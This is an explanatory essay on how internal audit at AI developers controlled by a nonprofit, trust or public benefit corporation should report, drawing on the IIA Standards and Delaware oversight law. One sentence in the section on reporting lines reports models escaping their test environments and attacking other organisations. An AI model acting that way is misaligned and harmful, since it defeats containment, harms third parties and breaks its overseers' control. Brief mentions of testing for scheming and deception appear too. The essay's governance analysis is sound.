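# Whom internal audit should answer to in AI developers controlled by a nonprofit, a trust or a public benefit corporation board

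## What internal audit does and why layered control complicates its reporting line

Internal audit is the function inside a company that checks, independently of the managers who run it, whether the company's governance, risk management and controls work. Its head, whatever the job title, is the chief audit executive. Under the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, this person answers to the board and not to the managers whose work the function checks. In most companies it is clear which board that is. But some AI developers have a second body behind the company's board, whose job is to keep the company to a mission. At OpenAI this is a nonprofit foundation that appoints the board of the operating company, which builds and sells the AI systems, and at Anthropic it is a trust that elects most of the directors.

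Suppose an internal auditor at such a developer finds that a recent model was released without the safety committee sign-off that company policy requires. The product team says a senior executive told them to go ahead without it. The auditor has to report this to someone. The chief executive is the obvious person to tell first, unless the chief executive gave that instruction. The audit committee (the directors who oversee financial reporting, the outside auditor and, usually, internal audit) can require management to explain. A nonprofit above the company may have a committee that can stop the next release. Trustees may have no say over releases, but they elect most of the directors who will decide whether the executive keeps the job.

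Reporting to all of these bodies can breach the Standards, which prohibit auditors from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised parties unless a legal or professional duty requires it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users of its Bing search engine in India. It did so against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint safety board the two companies had set up to review systems before release, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Windows Central, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that an independent OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony about a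 different release in May 2026. She said Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, as Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts. These are second-hand reports and one witness's word, and no auditor appears in any of them. Still, they make a skipped safety sign-off plausible, and in the Indian case the director found out only because an employee decided to speak.

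### Internal audit and its neighbours

Internal audit mainly produces assurance, a statement measured against agreed criteria that lets directors and others place more confidence in how the organisation governs itself and controls its risks. In the case of the skipped sign-off, the policy is the criterion, the file with no signature is the condition, and the gap between them is a "finding", as the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines those terms. The auditor does not decide whether the model was too dangerous to release and cannot overrule the executive.

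People also use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit that insiders carry out. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the two uses. A group of employees that looks for ways to misuse an unreleased model and tells the research lead is doing an audit internally. But the group does not have to report to the board or be independent of management, so it is not internal audit in the professional sense.

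The outside financial auditor is an accounting firm that checks whether the company's financial statements follow a recognised accounting standard. A missing safety sign-off would not normally show up in those statements. Other outside audits, including governance audits, tend to cover a single point in time, and a developer may be reluctant to show outsiders its unreleased research. Internal auditors are there all year, see more, and notice things a document request would miss, such as norms and culture. Schuett concludes that a developer should have both internal and outside audits.

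Compliance and risk staff are harder to tell apart from internal audit. The profession uses the three lines model, which sorts people by what they do about risk. The first line is the managers and teams who run the business and own its risks, which at an AI developer means the people who train and ship models. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, including compliance, security, risk management and, by the same logic, the safety staff who run pre-release reviews. Internal audit is the third line and makes no management decisions. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *The Three Lines Model*, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board is still part of management, and the same would be true of a head of safety who regularly briefs a board committee. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive,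 as Schuett puts it, tells the board how much it can trust that report. The institute reissued the model in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims 2026) describes the same core structure with more guidance on independence and coordination.

Developers commission model evaluations from outside organisations such as METR, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model from audits of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, protection of the model's weights) and from audits of governance, which cover release gates, escalation paths and the power to override a control. It rates model-level audits as the most direct evidence about dangerous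 capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to become outdated, because jailbreaks and architectures keep changing. Governance audits cost less and stay useful longer. The ratings are based on auditing standards and the research literature, so they are informed judgement more than measurement. The skipped sign-off is plainly a governance matter, because someone released the model without the approval that policy required, even though it may have passed every evaluation.

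### Two reporting lines and the power to dismiss

A chief audit executive normally has two reporting lines. The functional line is to the body that approves internal audit's charter (the document that sets out its authority and scope), plan and budget, receives its results, and decides whether to appoint or remove the chief audit executive. The administrative line is to an executive, for day-to-day matters such as expenses, office space and personnel procedures.

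The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the head of internal audit report administratively to the chief executive. A lower-ranking executive will often run functions that internal audit has to check. The Standards give the example of an audit head who reports to the chief financial officer and must audit the treasury, which the chief financial officer also runs. Reporting at the chief executive's level also gives an auditor access to senior people and some standing to argue with them. The Institute's *Tone at the Top* (2026) tells directors that internal audit can be independent of management without being isolated from it.

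As part of functional reporting, the board should meet the chief audit executive without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. If the chief audit executive and senior management disagree over an audit's scope or findings in a way that could hamper internal audit's work, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts so it can decide whether to intervene.

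This separation protects auditors from managers who dislike them. Schuett describes the problem as a principal-agent problem. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but many work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A head of research whose career benefits from a launch has a reason to play down the risks, and an auditor whose job and budget depend on the same executives has a reason to go along. Executives can also weaken internal audit without firing the head of audit. If the chief executive cuts the only two engineers on the audit team who can read training logs, the team can still report on travel expenses but can no longer examine those logs. The Institute of Internal Auditors lists situations that can impair independence, including a budget too small for the charter's duties, pressure to suppress or change findings, and attempts to restrict access to records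 or people.

Under the Standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, but only gives senior management "input" on the executive's performance review and pay. Management therefore keeps some influence over the executive, and a board that wanted to remove that influence would have to take more power than the Standards require.

Events at OpenAI show how a concern can stall when it reaches only executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Helen Toner, a former director, alleged that Altman had on several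 occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). Toner had voted to remove Altman and is not a neutral witness, but an internal auditor could have tested her allegation by checking whether the processes that management described existed and whether anyone followed them.

It is harder to say whether a direct line to the board would have changed either outcome. Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the claimed benefits of internal audit, and directors can ignore an auditor about as easily as executives can.

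### The legal forms that put a second body behind the board

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive and oversee management. Developers with a mission have added a few legal devices to this chain.

A nonprofit corporation has a board but no owners. It must use its money for its stated purpose, and its directors commonly choose their own successors. It can decide who sits on a business's board by holding shares in that business or special rights under its charter.

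A public benefit corporation (PBC) has stockholders and can pay them profits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation and with the interests of those whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC. Its certificate, as quoted in Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The PBC form does not by itself add anyone to oversee the directors.

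Anthropic added a purpose trust for that. Trustees usually manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, which leaves open who can enforce it. In Anthropic's case, the company can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors but carries only a very small claim on the company's money. They can also request information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some things, such as confidential customer information. Morley and colleagues were Anthropic's outside counsel on the design, so they are a good source on how the parts fit together but a weaker one on how well the arrangement will work.

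Boards also delegate work to committees of directors. Internal audit usually reports to the audit committee, but another committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, may care more about a skipped safety sign-off. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 the Safety and Security Committee moved from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. It is now a committee of the foundation's board, one level above the operating company.

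An appointing body is a nonprofit board or group of trustees that sits outside the operating company's board and chooses all or most of the company's directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors counts two degrees of separation between a company's owners and what happens inside it, since the owners rely on directors and the directors rely on management. An appointing body is about as far away as the owners are. Unlike dispersed stockholders, it is a handful of people with a mission to protect, who could read an audit report if someone had the right to send them one.

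| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | Role of the second body | Where an audit report could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation with one board | Stockholders | There is none | The board or its audit committee |
| Nonprofit above a company (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board | Appoints the company's directors and may keep powers of its own, such as halting a release | The company's board or audit committee; the nonprofit's board or one of its committees |
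| Trust that elects directors without managing the company (Anthropic) | Trustees elect most of them, other stockholders the rest | Elects directors and can request information | The company's board or audit committee; the trustees, as far as their information right reaches |

The appointing body and the company's board can also share a director. If that director learns of the missing sign-off at a company meeting, it is unclear whether the appointing body knows.

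Former staff have already run into the problem of whom to address. After OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They explained that they wrote to all three because each has oversight responsibility for safety at the company. An internal auditor with a confidential file would also need to know which of these bodies may read it.

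### The parts of the question

A developer can have internal audit answer to different bodies or people for different purposes. Internal audit reports functionally to the body that can appoint and remove the chief audit executive, approve the plan and budget, and receive the results. It reports administratively to the executive who handles its administrative matters. A body with information rights may receive reports or attend meetings but cannot direct internal audit. Escalation rights allow or oblige internal audit to take a matter past its usual reporting body to another named body, for instance when the usual body does nothing or is itself the subject of the finding.

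A developer with a nonprofit parent could, for example, have internal audit report functionally to the company's audit committee and administratively to the chief executive. It could also require the auditor to send copies of every safety finding to the nonprofit's safety committee, and to go to the nonprofit's full board if the audit committee has not acted within thirty days. The auditor who found the missing sign-off would then know where to report it, and the body that can stop the next release would learn of it immediately.

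A body with only an information right can learn that the sign-off was missing but cannot stop someone else from dismissing the auditor who found out. Splitting functional reporting itself is riskier still. If the company's board sets the budget and the nonprofit's board decides on dismissal, the auditor answers to two boards that may disagree about how much a delayed release is worth. The Institute of Internal Auditors does not rule out such a split, since it defines "board" in an organisation with several governing bodies as the body or bodies with authority to give internal audit its powers and role.

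## Finding the body that the audit standards call the board

In the glossary of its 2024 Standards, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines the board as the "highest-level body charged with governance". Its examples include a company's directors or their audit committee, boards of trustees or governors, and groups of elected or politically appointed officials. Any other body with "authority over the relevant governance functions" can also qualify. If an organisation has more than one governing body, the board is the "body or bodies authorized" to give internal audit "the appropriate authority, role, and responsibilities". Only an organisation with no such body may treat its chief executive or senior management as the board.

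That last provision means that a developer with directors cannot name its chief executive as the board for audit purposes, no matter how much of the company the chief executive controls in practice.

Which body is "highest-level" depends on which organisation internal audit serves. If internal audit serves only the operating company, the highest-level body is the company's own board of directors, even if a nonprofit or trust stands above it. If a nonprofit parent sets up one audit function for itself and the company together, the organisation is the whole group, and the nonprofit's board is at the top. The guidance to Standard 6.1 lets internal audit cover all or part of an organisation, so someone must decide what it covers before anyone can identify the highest-level body.

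When a company has several governing bodies, the rule identifies the board by who has the authority to empower internal audit, not by rank. The IIA is a professional association and cannot grant that authority, so it has to come from the law, the company's certificate of incorporation or an agreement between the bodies.

The previous edition of the Standards, from 2017, gave more help with ruling candidates out. In it, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defined the board as the highest body with responsibility to direct or oversee the organisation's activities and hold senior management accountable, and said it typically had members from outside management. The 2024 edition dropped those phrases and added the rule for several bodies. Unusual structures now fit more easily, but a reader has less to go on when a candidate looks doubtful. The reader must rely on the word "governance",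 which the IIA still defines as the processes and structures that the board puts in place to "inform, direct, manage, and monitor" the organisation's activities. The definitions of "board" and "governance" are circular, since each relies on the other. Still, the wording counts against treating trustees as the board if they elect directors and otherwise leave the company alone, because they do little to direct or monitor its activities.

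The audit standards include "trustees" in their examples of a board. At a university or charity, a board of trustees normally governs the organisation itself. But trustees who hold shares in an AI developer in order to elect its directors govern the trust, and their title doesn't make them the developer's board.

### What the board has to do

The Standards put the board's duties under three principles: the board authorises internal audit (Principle 6), protects its independence (Principle 7) and oversees it (Principle 8). The chief audit executive is responsible for meeting the requirements. What the directors and senior managers have to do appears separately, as "essential conditions", because an auditor cannot make a board do anything. The main ones for the board are these:

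| Standard | What the board does |
|---|---|
| 6.1 Mandate | Discusses what authority, role and responsibilities internal audit should have, and approves them in the charter |
| 6.2 Charter | Approves the charter and reviews it when circumstances change, for example when the company's risks do |
| 6.3 Support | Approves the audit plan, budget and resource plan; works with management to give auditors unrestricted access to records, staff and premises |
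| 7.1 Independence | Establishes a direct reporting line; authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive |
| 7.2 Qualifications | Approves the chief audit executive's responsibilities and identifies the skills the job needs |
| 8.1 Interaction | Sets the criteria and process for escalating matters to it; uses audit results to judge how well the company's controls work; supports the chief audit executive in disagreements with management |
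| 8.2 Resources | Discusses at least once a year whether internal audit has enough people with the right skills |
| 8.3 Quality | Approves internal audit's performance objectives every year and assesses how well it works |
| 8.4 External assessment | Discusses the plan for an outside assessment of internal audit, which must take place at least every five years |

Most of the board's work in overseeing internal audit is regular. The Institute of Internal Auditors expects the board and the chief audit executive to communicate formally at least quarterly, with informal contact in between. Trustees who meet mainly to fill vacancies on the company's board would have to take on this regular oversight, which is a different kind of work.

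An audit committee also counts as the board, so the full board of directors does not have to oversee internal audit itself. The chief audit executive should normally tell senior management about private talks with the board, but the IIA makes an exception when they concern impropriety by a senior manager. An auditor who suspects that an executive let a model bypass its safety sign-off could therefore go to the audit committee without telling that executive.

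The IIA's examples of what to escalate under Standard 8.1 include a significant risk that exceeds the board's risk tolerance. In a company with two layers of control, whichever body counts as the board therefore decides how serious a finding must be before internal audit escalates it. A nonprofit with a safety mission might want to hear about every missing sign-off, while directors watching a competitor's launch might only want to hear about a missing sign-off if the model turned out to be dangerous.

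### Five questions to put to any candidate

The Standards contain no procedure for choosing between two possible boards, but their list of duties can be boiled down to five questions:

1. Can the body give auditors access to the operating company's records and staff?
2. Can it set internal audit's budget?
3. Can it protect the chief audit executive from dismissal?
4. Can it understand the findings?
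5. Can it act on them?

Access is the requirement an appointing body is most likely to fail. Under Standard 6.1, internal audit's authority comes from reporting directly to the board, and that authority gives auditors access to records and premises across the organisation. The body must therefore be able to order the company's managers to open their files to the auditors. A right to receive information is much weaker. For example, a trustee who may ask the company for a safety report cannot use that right to send an auditor into the release system to look for a missing signature.

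The body must be able to make decisions about internal audit's budget that the company's finance department has to follow. Standard 8.2 requires the chief audit executive to tell the board how a shortage of resources will affect the audit plan. A body that hears about a shortage but cannot make the company address it does not control the budget.

Protection from dismissal has to work before the dismissal happens. Suppose executives dismiss the head of internal audit in March and the appointing body replaces two directors in June. The threat of such replacements may make executives more careful, but by June the auditor has been gone for three months and the investigation has probably stopped.

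Understanding depends on skill, whereas the other four depend on legal power, so a body can improve its understanding by recruiting members or hiring advisers. The IIA's *Building an Effective Internal Audit Function in the Public Sector* advises that no single member of an audit committee needs every skill, as long as the committee as a whole is well versed in the relevant topics. The IIA's *Internal Auditing in Government and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for governments, suggests looking for expertise in cybersecurity, AI and data governance. Members without such expertise could understand that a signature is missing, but they might not see why it matters that the company ran its safety evaluations on an earlier version of the model than the one it released.

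A governing body needs more than one drastic power to act on audit findings. The IIA tells governments that such a body should monitor whether management carries out audit recommendations and hold it accountable if it doesn't. Most findings call for a small change, such as correcting an approval procedure or adding an access control. A body that can only halt a release or replace the directors will often do nothing, because either step would be out of proportion.

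A body that cannot grant access, set the budget or protect the auditor lacks the authority that the glossary's rule for several governing bodies requires, so it cannot be the board. A body that can do some of these things may be one of several "bodies" that together make up the board, if another body can do the rest. The definition doesn't disqualify a body for poor understanding, but poor understanding is a good reason to prefer a different body.

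For three typical candidates, leaving aside any special terms in a particular company's documents, the answers look like this:

| | Operating company's board | Parent nonprofit | Trust that can only elect directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records and staff | Yes | Only if the company's documents or an agreement give it this power | No |
| Budget | Yes | Only if the company's documents or an agreement give it this power | No |
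| Protection from dismissal | Yes | Yes, if a removal needs its consent; otherwise only by replacing directors | Only by replacing directors |
| Understanding | Depends on the members, who see the business regularly | Depends on the members, who may know the mission better than the operations | Depends on the trustees |
| Action on findings | Yes, on large and small ones | Through the directors it appoints, or through a special power such as halting a release | Only by replacing directors |

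The operating company's board has all the powers it needs but may not use them, because the chief executive may sit on it and its members may be keen to see the model released. Giving the work to an audit committee made up mostly or wholly of people from outside management helps, but less so when the finding concerns the directors themselves, for instance if they knew about the missing sign-off and let the release go ahead. The auditor then needs a right to escalate, which can be granted without moving the functional reporting line.

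The definition leaves open whether a parent nonprofit is the board, and the answer depends on the nonprofit's powers. A nonprofit that appoints the company's entire board but has no other power is in much the same position as the trust. If company documents also let it approve the audit charter and budget and block the dismissal of the chief audit executive, the nonprofit could be the board, or share the role with the company's directors, since the glossary allows for "bodies" in the plural.

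A nonprofit's safety committee is a harder case. The phrase "authority over the relevant governance functions" is loose enough that a committee able to halt a release could claim to have it, especially for audits of release decisions. But the power to halt a release doesn't include the power to see the company's files, fund the audit team or protect its head from dismissal. The committee would need those powers, or would need to share the role with a body that has them.

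The definition excludes a trust that can only elect directors. The Standards also apply to internal audit services from external providers, so the trustees could hire an outside audit firm, but the firm would need the company's permission to examine anything, and the trustees cannot grant that permission. The trustees can receive reports under an information right, or gain more powers if whoever controls the company's governing documents agrees to amend them.

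### Guidance for public bodies with several layers

The closest official guidance to this problem concerns government. A public agency may have its own governing board, a minister who appoints its head and a legislature that approves its budget. *Building an Effective Internal Audit Function in the Public Sector* warns that several levels of governance, some of them outside the organisation, can compromise internal audit's reporting line, oversight and funding. It advises keeping internal audit accountable to the organisation's own governing body and says auditors should avoid bypassing management to approach elected officials outside the organisation, though the IIA counts such officials among those with an interest in the results.

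*Internal Auditing in Government and the Public Sector* seems less strict. Where an audit committee isn't practical, it allows the governing body to be a parliamentary committee, an independent commission or a minister "acting in a formal governance capacity". The IIA gives less weight there to the body's exact structure than to whether it can receive independent and direct communications from auditors, review significant findings, monitor management's response and hold management accountable for fixing problems.

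The two papers are compatible if formal authority determines whether a minister counts as an agency's board. A minister can receive the agency's internal audit reports as its board if the law makes the minister responsible for governing it, but not if the minister merely takes an interest in the agency or appointed the person running it. By the same reasoning, choosing an AI developer's directors does not make a nonprofit or a trust the board for internal audit purposes, but the company's governing documents could give it that role.

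One of the IIA's concerns, that politicians might use audit results for partisan ends, does not apply to nonprofits or trusts, because they do not stand for election. Their members may have other interests, though. A nonprofit that owns shares in the company gains when the company's value rises, which may make it less eager to read about a skipped safety check. The IIA also advises auditors against going around management, but an auditor who reports to the appointing body by a route that the company's board has approved is not doing that. *Building an Effective Internal Audit Function in the Public Sector* accepts that results can go outside the organisation if the charter and the law provide for it.

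The IIA's *How to Implement the Global Internal Audit Standards in the Public Sector* (2025), a joint paper with its European confederation, notes that the board of a public organisation may only set policy and have no say over the chief audit executive's duties, appointment, removal or pay. A nonprofit board that guards the mission but leaves all hiring to the company is in the same position. Where no suitable board exists, the paper advises finding out who has the authority to approve the charter and setting up an audit committee that can oversee internal audit. Practitioners wrote the paper by going through the Standards one at a time and noting what was difficult, so it is a decent guide to where auditors get stuck. It does not compare how well different arrangements perform.

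Governments also have to decide whether several agencies should share one internal audit function. Sharing saves money and makes methods more consistent, according to *Building an Effective Internal Audit Function in the Public Sector*, but the auditors may know each organisation less well. A nonprofit that wants one function for itself and its AI company faces the same trade-off. Most of what needs auditing, including model training, security and release decisions, happens inside the company, so auditors based in the nonprofit would start out knowing less about it.

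The IIA also recommends that a change of government not automatically remove everyone on a governing body, because it wants these bodies insulated from party politics. The recommendation fits AI developers, though awkwardly. If an appointing body replaced a company's whole audit committee at once, the auditor would have to report to strangers, possibly halfway through an investigation. But an appointing body exists partly to replace directors who have failed. Staggering the changes would preserve some continuity without removing that power.

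### What to document when the usual conditions are missing

Where an organization has several boards or a structure with several tiers, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) advises that the chief audit executive should document which governing structure internal audit reports to and how it is consistent with the definition of the board. This advice applies to a developer with two layers of control. In the Standards, "should" marks a preferred practice and "must" a requirement, according to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024). A developer would still be unwise to treat the record as optional, because without it an auditor with an urgent finding has to work out the structure alone.

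When an essential condition is missing, the chief audit executive must first explain to the board and senior management, with examples, how its absence could affect internal audit. If all three agree that the condition is unnecessary, the chief audit executive must document the reasons and the alternative conditions that make up for it. If they don't agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that internal audit cannot conform with the Standards, and should then record why the board or management refuses the condition, share the record with both and make it available to the outside assessor.

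If a company's chief executive can dismiss the chief audit executive without anyone else's approval, the company does not meet Standard 7.1's expectation that the board authorises removals. The company might offer a substitute, such as giving the audit committee thirty days' notice and written reasons. The chief audit executive would have to judge whether that is adequate. It probably isn't unless the committee can also stop the dismissal, because notice alone only informs the directors.

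If the governing structure does not support internal audit's independence, Standard 7.1 requires the chief audit executive to document the features that limit independence and any safeguards that could help. At an AI developer, this might mean recording that the people who can replace the audit committee also run the teams under audit.

Standard 4.1 covers requirements that auditors cannot meet. The chief audit executive must document and communicate the circumstances, the alternative actions, their impact and the reasons for them. The IIA presents such departures as exceptional, and the alternative actions should still achieve the standard's purpose. If a law prevents auditors from following one part of the Standards, they must still follow the rest and disclose what they could not follow.

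These records go out of date. The chief audit executive must confirm internal audit's independence to the board at least once a year, and should revisit the arrangements after a reorganisation or a change in the board's composition that affects the reporting line. The Institute of Internal Auditors also recommends formally reviewing such changes every year. For an AI developer, a new class of shares or a new power for the nonprofit would justify an earlier review.

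The weakness of this documentation is that a record of the board's refusal to protect the auditor goes to that same board and to management. An outside assessor could object, but may not arrive for up to five years. A developer could shorten the wait by giving the appointing body a right to see the record as soon as the chief audit executive writes it. Even a trust that cannot count as the board under the standards could then use the record when deciding which directors to re-elect.

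## What the law settles before anyone chooses

Under the audit standards, the law and a company's own documents determine which body has authority over internal audit. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic, PBC are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a corporation's board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The power to elect directors does not by itself give anyone a share of the board's authority to manage the company.

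Under the exception for the certificate, a company's certificate can give some of the board's powers to another person, who then takes on the duties that go with them. Since 2024, section 122(18) has also allowed a company to agree by contract with its stockholders not to take certain steps without someone's consent. A nonprofit or a trust that holds shares could therefore negotiate for a veto over the dismissal of the chief audit executive, which it does not have by default.

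### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors must also make sure that news of serious problems reaches them. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996). A company needs an information and reporting system that routinely brings the right matters to the board in time. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, 2022) traces how later courts developed the duty. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors can breach it by failing to implement any reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it. Either way, a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough.

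*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is probably the most useful case for an AI developer. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, and for several years official notices of food safety deficiencies did not reach it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the directors go ahead because food safety was "essential and mission critical" to the business. It added that directors have great discretion to design a system that suits their company.

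*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends this reasoning to companies that increasingly run their operations through AI agents. If the agents' risks are central to the business and the board has no system for learning of them, the directors may be in a similar position to Blue Bell's. The analogy seems at least as strong for a company that builds the models, since the risk of a dangerous release is about as central to its business as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker's.

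One weakness in the analogy is that *Marchand* is about "central compliance risks", which usually means risks of breaking the law. A developer that ignores its own voluntary safety policy may have made a bad decision without breaking any law. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI developers, narrows this gap by requiring large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish. If the framework promises a sign-off before each release, a missing sign-off may violate the law as well as the policy.

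The duty makes it hard to defend a reporting line that bypasses the operating company's board. Suppose a developer sends internal audit's safety findings only to a committee of its nonprofit parent. The company's directors then need some other way to learn that a model was released without the sign-off it needed. If the head of safety briefs them regularly and candidly, they have probably met the legal minimum, because *Caremark* does not require internal audit. If nobody briefs them, they are close to the position of Blue Bell's directors, and it doesn't help them much that the nonprofit's committee knew, because the duty concerns what reaches the company's own board. The duty doesn't dictate who approves the audit budget or appoints the chief audit executive.

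Delaware courts have extended the duty of oversight to officers, who must report warning signs in their own area to those above them. A chief audit executive who is an officer would probably have this duty in addition to whatever the charter requires.

Two decisions about Boeing suggest that directors have little reason to fear that more audit reports will help plaintiffs claim the board ignored warnings. In 2021, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim against the directors to proceed, partly because a former director had conceded failures in the board's oversight of safety. Boeing had responded to the crashes by creating a safety committee of independent directors and having management report on safety risks at each board meeting. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of another Boeing jet in midair, and stockholders sued again.

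This time the court dismissed the case. The stockholders had argued that nearly every update Boeing's board received on manufacturing risks was a red flag. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the "volume and depth" of Boeing's reporting as evidence of disloyalty, and held that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows. An audit finding that an AI developer skipped the sign-off for one model would be quite similar to a later accident with another model whose sign-off was skipped. Directors who read such a finding should therefore respond to it and record their response.

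The company's own records matter because plaintiffs in board-oversight cases often start by inspecting them. In *Marchand* and in the 2021 Boeing case, plaintiffs used those records to argue that the board had never discussed the central risk. If an audit report exists only in a nonprofit's files, the company's minutes may likewise show no board discussion of the risks it covers.

The duty is fairly weak as a threat. Courts still call it possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win a judgment on, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over a cybersecurity failure at Marriott because the directors had made a good-faith attempt at a reasonable system. Lawyers disagree about how much *Marchand* changed. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) says oversight claims now survive motions to dismiss more easily, and lists settlements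 of $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta. Markel and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, think the legal standard did not change and plaintiffs brought better evidence.

The Blue Bell case became the first *Caremark* claim to go to trial. The trial ended in late March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted soon afterwards that the directors would very probably win, even though their testimony about the company's reporting had surprised the court. A developer whose board receives a vague safety briefing every quarter might well satisfy a court, but it would still fall far short of the unrestricted access and protected auditor that the audit standards call for.

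### What stockholders and trustees owe

Stockholders generally owe the company no such duty and may vote as they like, but a controlling stockholder owes some duties. In the *Sears Hometown* case of 2024, the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to change how the company is run must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. This limits how a controller uses its power but does not oblige it to set up a reporting system or look for problems. A nonprofit that appoints a company's directors and never asks about safety sign-offs would therefore probably not breach Delaware company law. Its own directors still have duties to the nonprofit, however, and charity law or a settlement with a state attorney general may add others.

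Trustees must follow trust law and the agreement that set up their trust. Trust law sometimes comes closer than company law to imposing a duty of oversight. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), a bank held almost all the shares of a family property company as trustee. It did not ask for enough information while the company lost money on a speculative development. An English court held the bank liable because a prudent person with that much control would have found out what was happening and intervened.

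It is doubtful how far this applies to a trust that elects an AI developer's directors. The English bank had to protect the value of the shares for the family. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, its shares may be worth very little, and an English decision does not bind a Delaware court. Unless the trust agreement requires more, the trustees, unlike the company's directors, may be free to stay fairly ignorant of the company's affairs. A design that relies on the trustees to follow up audit findings therefore needs to put that duty in writing.

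### A public benefit corporation still has one board

Ordinary corporation law governs a Delaware public benefit corporation except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions add to it or change it. Section 362 defines the form. Under Section 365, the board "shall manage or direct" the company in a way that balances profit, public benefit and the interests of those affected. Neither section creates a second body, such as a council of affected people.

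Mira Murati set up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 as a public benefit corporation and announced no nonprofit or trust to choose its directors. An internal auditor there who found that staff had skipped a model's safety sign-off would have one board to tell. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh other people's interests only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a benefit corporation, by contrast, can delay a profitable release to protect the public without having to argue that the delay will eventually benefit stockholders financially.

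The Court of Chancery first ruled in writing on how the duties of public benefit corporation directors work in a sale of control on July 29, 2026. In *Drakes Landing*, MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. In a conventional company, directors selling control must seek the best price reasonably available. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, report that the court found this rule incompatible with the balancing duty and did not apply it.

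The court dismissed the claims under section 365(b), which protects a balancing decision if it is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The stockholders conceded that the directors on the special committee were disinterested, and they challenged only the committee's search for other financing, not how it weighed the remaining interests. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to inform themselves about each of the three interests and to show this in their minutes. For an AI developer's board, an audit report on whether a safety review took place is good evidence about the risk to the public. A board that approves a release without asking for such evidence may find it harder to call its decision informed. This is an inference from a financing case, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that case law on these duties is still scarce,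 even though nearly two dozen public benefit corporations trade on public markets or plan to.

Few people can enforce the balancing duty in court. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by a badly tested model could not sue them for failing to balance. Section 367 limits such suits to stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty under the rules that limit directors' damages and let the company repay their legal costs.

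Section 366 requires one routine report on the mission, a statement to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include objective facts, measured against standards the board has chosen. A foundation or trust that holds shares would receive it, and a company could have internal audit check the facts first. But a skipped sign-off could be nearly two years old by the time stockholders read about it. The certificate or bylaws can require the company to issue the statement more often, publish it or have a third party certify it.

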